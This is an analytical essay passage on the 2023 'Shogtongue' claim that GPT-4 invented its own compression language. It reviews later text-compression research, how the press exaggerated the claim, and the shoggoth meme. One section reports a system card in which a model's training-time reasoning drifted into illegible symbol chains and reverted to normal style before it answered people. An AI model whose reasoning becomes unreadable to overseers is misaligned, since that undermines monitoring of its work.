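Researchers have since built systems that do much of what Wrigley and Nguyen described, but they had to train models for it. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) describes a model trained to turn text into "Z-tokens" and back. At a compression ratio of 1/4, it rebuilt the original almost perfectly. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the text with lists of numbers that a model can take in directly, and reports BLEU-4 scores near or above 0.99. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences two texts have in common, with 1 for a perfect match. A text can score 0.99 and still contain a wrong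 word, so the paper also counts exact matches.

Training doesn't guarantee success. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) examined xRAG, a method that squeezes a whole passage into a single vector, and found that the model could recover the general topic but not the key details. Still, the better systems show that a model can restore a text almost exactly from a compact code that only a model can read. Training corrects such a system over many examples until the code and its reader fit each other. Nobody trained GPT-4 this way on the strings it wrote for Taelin or Fodor.

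Shogtongue is more like methods whose compressed output is still text, and these have had more modest results. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026), an algorithm deletes selected parts of a text and a language model fills them in. With mild deletion, the model recovered between 89% and 95% of the named entities, such as people and places. Its errors were fluent, plausible substitutions, much as Ted Chiang had described. The paper therefore recommends three safeguards for storing an AI agent's memory this way, none of which Nguyen's users had: using only mild deletion, keeping names, quantities and commitments word for word, and labeling the rest as reconstructed.

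*Lossless Prompt Compression via Dictionary-Encoding and In-Context Learning* (2026) develops an idea close to the lookup table that Taelin preferred. An algorithm replaces repeated passages with short codes, and the model gets the dictionary along with the compressed text. The prompt contains all the information in the original, but the model may still make small errors when it writes the original out, even if it interprets the compressed version correctly.

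For someone who only wants to continue a chat, it may be enough that a model understands the compressed text, even if it can't reconstruct the original. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) therefore tests a compressed text in two ways. One model answers questions directly from it, and a model also answers them after another model has reconstructed the passage. The lower score counts, because a text can do well on one test and badly on the other. *SemanticZip* (2026), a pilot study, has a separate model recover individual units of meaning from the compressed text without seeing the original. This checks details better than a single cosine similarity, but the researchers chose the units and the matching rules, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the scoring partly circular.

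Nobody appears to have repeated the Vanderbilt experiment with all of these improvements. A repeat would need unpublished texts, token counts and a plain summary of equal length, and ideally a second model from another company to read the strings. Newer models would probably expand terse notes better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they can't determine which details a particular writer left out.

### Notation that emerged in training

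A case from 2026 is closer to an invented notation, because the model apparently developed it without being asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model's written reasoning became illegible in some long training runs, with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emoji. In the worst examples, which came from a card puzzle, the model began in ordinary language and drifted into dense chains of card symbols, arrows and skulls. It usually returned to a more normal style shortly before it answered a person or used a tool. This happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A shorthand that helps solve puzzles can therefore become established over many attempts, whereas GPT-4 wrote its abbreviations on request, in a single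 reply, and learned nothing from whether a later chat could read them. The purpose also differed, since the model used the notation to work on a puzzle and didn't have to restore a text from it. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, a blog post about the Anthropic document, first describes the models as "seemingly inventing their own internal language" but ends by calling the result more compression than language. Anthropic didn't claim that the model had a language, and its account includes no test of whether the symbols kept their meaning between puzzles.

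## Why the claim spread

Hardly any of these measurements existed when the claim reached the press. The Vanderbilt paper came out the same month, and the trained compressors came years later. A journalist checking the claim in April 2023 had a few tweets to go by and could try the prompts.

Newsletters covered the prompts first, with Pirate Wires on 5 April and Albert soon after. The general technology press seems to have taken an interest only after Jeremy Nguyen's thread of 10 April. Digital Trends wrote about it that week, BGR picked up the thread from Digital Trends, and by 12 April a blog had reposted TechRadar's story. On 15 April, *ChatGPT created its own language to break free from word limits* (Dixit, 2023) brought the story to readers of the Indian magazine Business Today.

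None of these articles gives likes, retweets or views for the Shogtongue posts, so the story's spread can be measured only roughly, by counting the outlets that covered it.

### The headlines and the articles under them

| | What ChatGPT or GPT-4 did, in the headline | Limits given in the text |
|---|---|---|
| BGR | "Just Invented Its Own Language" | works only in ChatGPT with GPT-4; other platforms that use the API struggle |
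| TechRadar | "made its own language to extend conversations" | needs explicit instructions; extra context reduces errors; GPT-3.5 can't read the strings; the API struggles |
| Tom's Guide | "made its own 'Shogtongue' language to blow past the word limit" | not completely reliable; fails with GPT-3.5 and the API; the writer's own attempts failed |
| Digital Trends | "made up its own language to expand its memory" | results aren't perfect, so context might help |
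| Dixit | "created its own language to break free from word limits" | "a work in progress"; needs context |
| Albert | "has developed its own language that humans can't read" | others still have to reproduce it consistently |

The word "language" came from the posts, not from journalists. Mckay Wrigley had written that GPT-4 *has* a language, and Nguyen had wondered where it learned one, but most headlines reported that ChatGPT had invented or created something. They also omitted that GPT-4 wrote these strings because users asked for them. TechRadar corrected this further down in its article, explaining that ChatGPT won't compress a chat by itself when it runs out of room and that the user has to ask with "very specific instructions".

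Most of the articles described the trick's limits more fully than their headlines suggest. Readers who finished the BGR piece learned that the free version of ChatGPT wouldn't work, but Dixit never mentioned GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so readers with free accounts had no warning. Nearly all the limits concerned how well the trick works and with which model. Apart from Albert, who left open whether a "universal" GPT-4 language existed, none of these writers questioned whether the strings were a language.

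Some press coverage went further than the posts. Nguyen had promised conversations 5 to 10 times as long, but Tom's Guide said users could keep them going "seemingly indefinitely". TechRadar wrote that pasting the string into a new chat "essentially recreates that same exact conversation". Neither outlet offered a test to support its claim.

Tom's Guide was the only general outlet to report trying the method. The writer copied Nguyen's prompt word for word, and ChatGPT mostly responded by summarising the conversation. When it did produce encoded text, a new chat couldn't pick up the context. The article doesn't give the number of attempts or the model, so the writer may have used GPT-3.5, which Nguyen had warned against. The writer also counted the summaries as failures, although Victor Taelin had recommended plain summaries for this purpose. The article doesn't mention whether anyone tested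 one in a new chat.

All six outlets relied on the same few tweets by Greg Fodor and Nguyen, and some relied on each other, so together they provide little independent confirmation. Analytics India Magazine repeated, in nearly the same words, Digital Trends' worry that longer chats might confuse ChatGPT as they had confused Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Its article also shares several phrases with Dixit's, so one probably borrowed from the other, or both from a third article.

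Press coverage introduced errors. TechRadar gave Nguyen's limit as "8,000K words", which would be eight million. BGR called Nguyen a "writer", while the two Indian articles said "AI researcher". Analytics India Magazine reported that Fodor introduced the new language himself, which contradicts the other outlets' headlines. Dixit mistakenly wrote that Fodor chose the name because ChatGPT's compressed text resembled the way people play shogi, a Japanese board game, although Fodor's string contains the word "shoggoth".

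### The disavowal that nobody printed

None of this coverage included Taelin's dismissal of the idea that GPT-4 had an alien language. BGR, TechRadar, Tom's Guide, Digital Trends, Dixit and Analytics India Magazine didn't mention him. Pirate Wires credited him and linked to GitHub, where he had put his notes, but didn't report his opinion of the trick.

Timing may partly explain this. Taelin's notes are undated, but he seems to have added to them over time. A shorter copy includes his remark that the compressed text was longer in tokens, but not his request that people stop hyping the prompt. In the longer copy, he also writes that he had no idea why this was "still going", which he is unlikely to have written on the first day. The Pirate Wires writer may therefore have seen only the remark about tokens, or none of the notes. The later journalists had less reason to look for the notes, because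 they started from Nguyen's thread, and the tweets they reproduced from it don't mention Taelin.

Elsewhere, *AI 6 Agents of Change*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, expressed doubt about GPT-4's compression in its table of contents: "Needs more investigation. It's not lossless." This was fair, but it was one line in a long list of the week's AI news and gave readers nothing to try.

### A real problem

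The best-documented reason for the interest is that people wanted longer chats. TechRadar explained that when a conversation grew too long, ChatGPT might stop mid-sentence, and the user had to start a new chat. Microsoft had also limited the length of Bing conversations after long ones led the chatbot to argue with users.

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, joked about limited context windows in a tweet on 25 March, writing that people thought they wanted flying cars, "but really we wanted 32000 tokens". The Decoder's *MemoryGPT is like ChatGPT with long-term memory* quoted the tweet, noted that larger context windows take a lot of computing power, and suggested that chatbots might need a separate long-term memory. Nguyen's method seemed to provide one with only a prompt.

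All six general outlets presented Shogtongue as a way around the limit. Tom's Guide put "This is how to get longer chats" under its headline. Pirate Wires fully explained Fodor's more exotic idea, that people could learn GPT-4's dialects and control it through them, but none of the six mentioned it. The timing also suggests that the practical use drew the coverage, since the idea of a secret language had been on Twitter for several days before Nguyen turned it into a practical tip. That is a short time, though, and the press might have caught up anyway.

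The claim was both a strange story and a possible way to save tokens, and both attracted the AutoGPT user who compressed his planning chat into nine labels. A tweet about GPT-4 creating its own "language" caught his attention, and he tried the method because he was running out of tokens.

### Easy to try, hard to check

Anyone with access to GPT-4 could try Shogtongue within a minute. Albert told his subscribers to paste in Fodor's string and press enter, and wrote that it "honestly feels like magic when you try it". He also pointed them to OpenAI's new token counter, where they could compare the length of an original and its compressed version. This was a useful check, but they couldn't apply it to Fodor's string because it came without the original text.

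In a February essay on ChatGPT, which Max Read quotes in *Spooky fun*, Ted Chiang had explained why an inexact result can be so impressive. He compared the chatbot to a student. A student who repeats a textbook word for word may only have memorised it, while one who rephrases it seems to have understood it. Chiang concluded that, with words, "lossy compression looks smarter than lossless compression". He was writing about ChatGPT in general, but the point fits Fodor's string well. A program that unpacked 65 characters into a stored story would be an ordinary file compressor, but GPT-4 wrote a fluent new story each time, which looked like comprehension.

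Chiang's explanation doesn't cover everything, because exact reconstructions impressed people too. Wrigley's React component came back with "100% accuracy", and so did Pirate Wires' Rick Astley chorus. People took loose reconstructions as a sign of understanding and exact ones as a sign of a perfect code. When the trick failed completely, Nguyen's warnings about GPT-3.5 and the API let users conclude that they had the wrong model. The warnings were probably honest, but they made the claim harder to disprove.

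The press articles don't show how many people tried the trick, or how many gave up without posting about it. People are more likely to share a screenshot of a secret language than one of a dull summary, so the successes on Twitter probably made the trick look more reliable than it was. This is an inference from how people usually behave online, since nobody collected the failures.

### The words in the prompt

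Fodor's decompression prompt to GPT-4 described the text as "in your own language". Wrigley then wrote of GPT-4's "own compression language", Nguyen wrote of its "own weird language", and the headlines used "its own language". These similarities don't prove that one writer took the wording from another. Wrigley might have come up with the phrase himself after looking at the odd strings.

The wording probably helped the claim spread. If people had instead adopted Taelin's phrase, "own abbreviations", the same screenshots would have supported a far less striking headline, that ChatGPT can write abbreviations and read them again.

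### The shoggoth and its mask

The name added to this impression, at least for people who followed AI on Twitter. In Lovecraft's fiction, shoggoths are shapeless servants that eventually rebelled against the ancient race that bred them. On 30 December 2022 a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest posted a rough drawing of two shoggoths. One was labelled "GPT-3", after OpenAI's earlier model. The other wore a small smiley-face mask and was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. The joke was that this training puts a friendly face on something alien without changing what is underneath.

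TetraspaceWest told the New York Times that the shoggoth stands for something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand" (excerpted in O'Toole, *Meme in AI*, linguistics mailing list, 2024). The drawing didn't necessarily imply that the model was evil or conscious.

The shoggoth meme was near its height when Fodor chose the name Shogtongue. In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 relevant Twitter posts from a ten-year period and found that posting was especially frequent for five months from February 2023. The meme's audience grew quickly. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, the original drawing had 621 likes, while a version that Elon Musk posted on 22 February got 72,000 before he deleted it.

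By then people were using the shoggoth image for more than RLHF. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Lambert describes a second branch of the meme, in which people treat any moment when the chatbot drops its usual manner as a glimpse of the creature behind the mask. A line of clipped words and emoji, written "for yourself", looks like such a moment. To someone with this picture in mind, "Shogtongue" meant that the monster had spoken in its own voice. Lambert doesn't discuss the April posts, so this connection is an interpretation, though Albert confirmed at the time that the shoggoth imagery had inspired the name.

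The picture assumes that there is a single creature behind the mask. According to Lambert, someone on LessWrong questioned this in March 2023, asking whether a language model might be "just a pile of masks". The writer Gwern answered that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. But even if Gwern was right, that something need not have a language. GPT-4 could write terse notes on request as one more style, just as it wrote sonnets or legal letters.

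The shoggoth meme does little to explain why the general press covered the claim, because hardly any of the articles mention it. Digital Trends said the name suited a short prompt that turns into a long story, since shoggoths change shape. BGR and TechRadar didn't explain the name. The New York Times article that introduced the meme to a wider public didn't appear until 30 May, so most readers of the April stories probably didn't recognize the reference.

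Older stories about AI languages may have made the new one easier to believe, but there is little direct evidence for this. Only Analytics India Magazine drew the connection, recalling that in 2017 Google had claimed its translation tool could generate its own language, and that the same year two Facebook chatbots had started talking to each other in their own language and "had to be shut down". That phrase sounds ominous, but the article doesn't explain why Facebook ended the experiment. None of the six general outlets mentioned the closest precedent, the secret vocabulary that some people thought they had found in 2022 in DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator.
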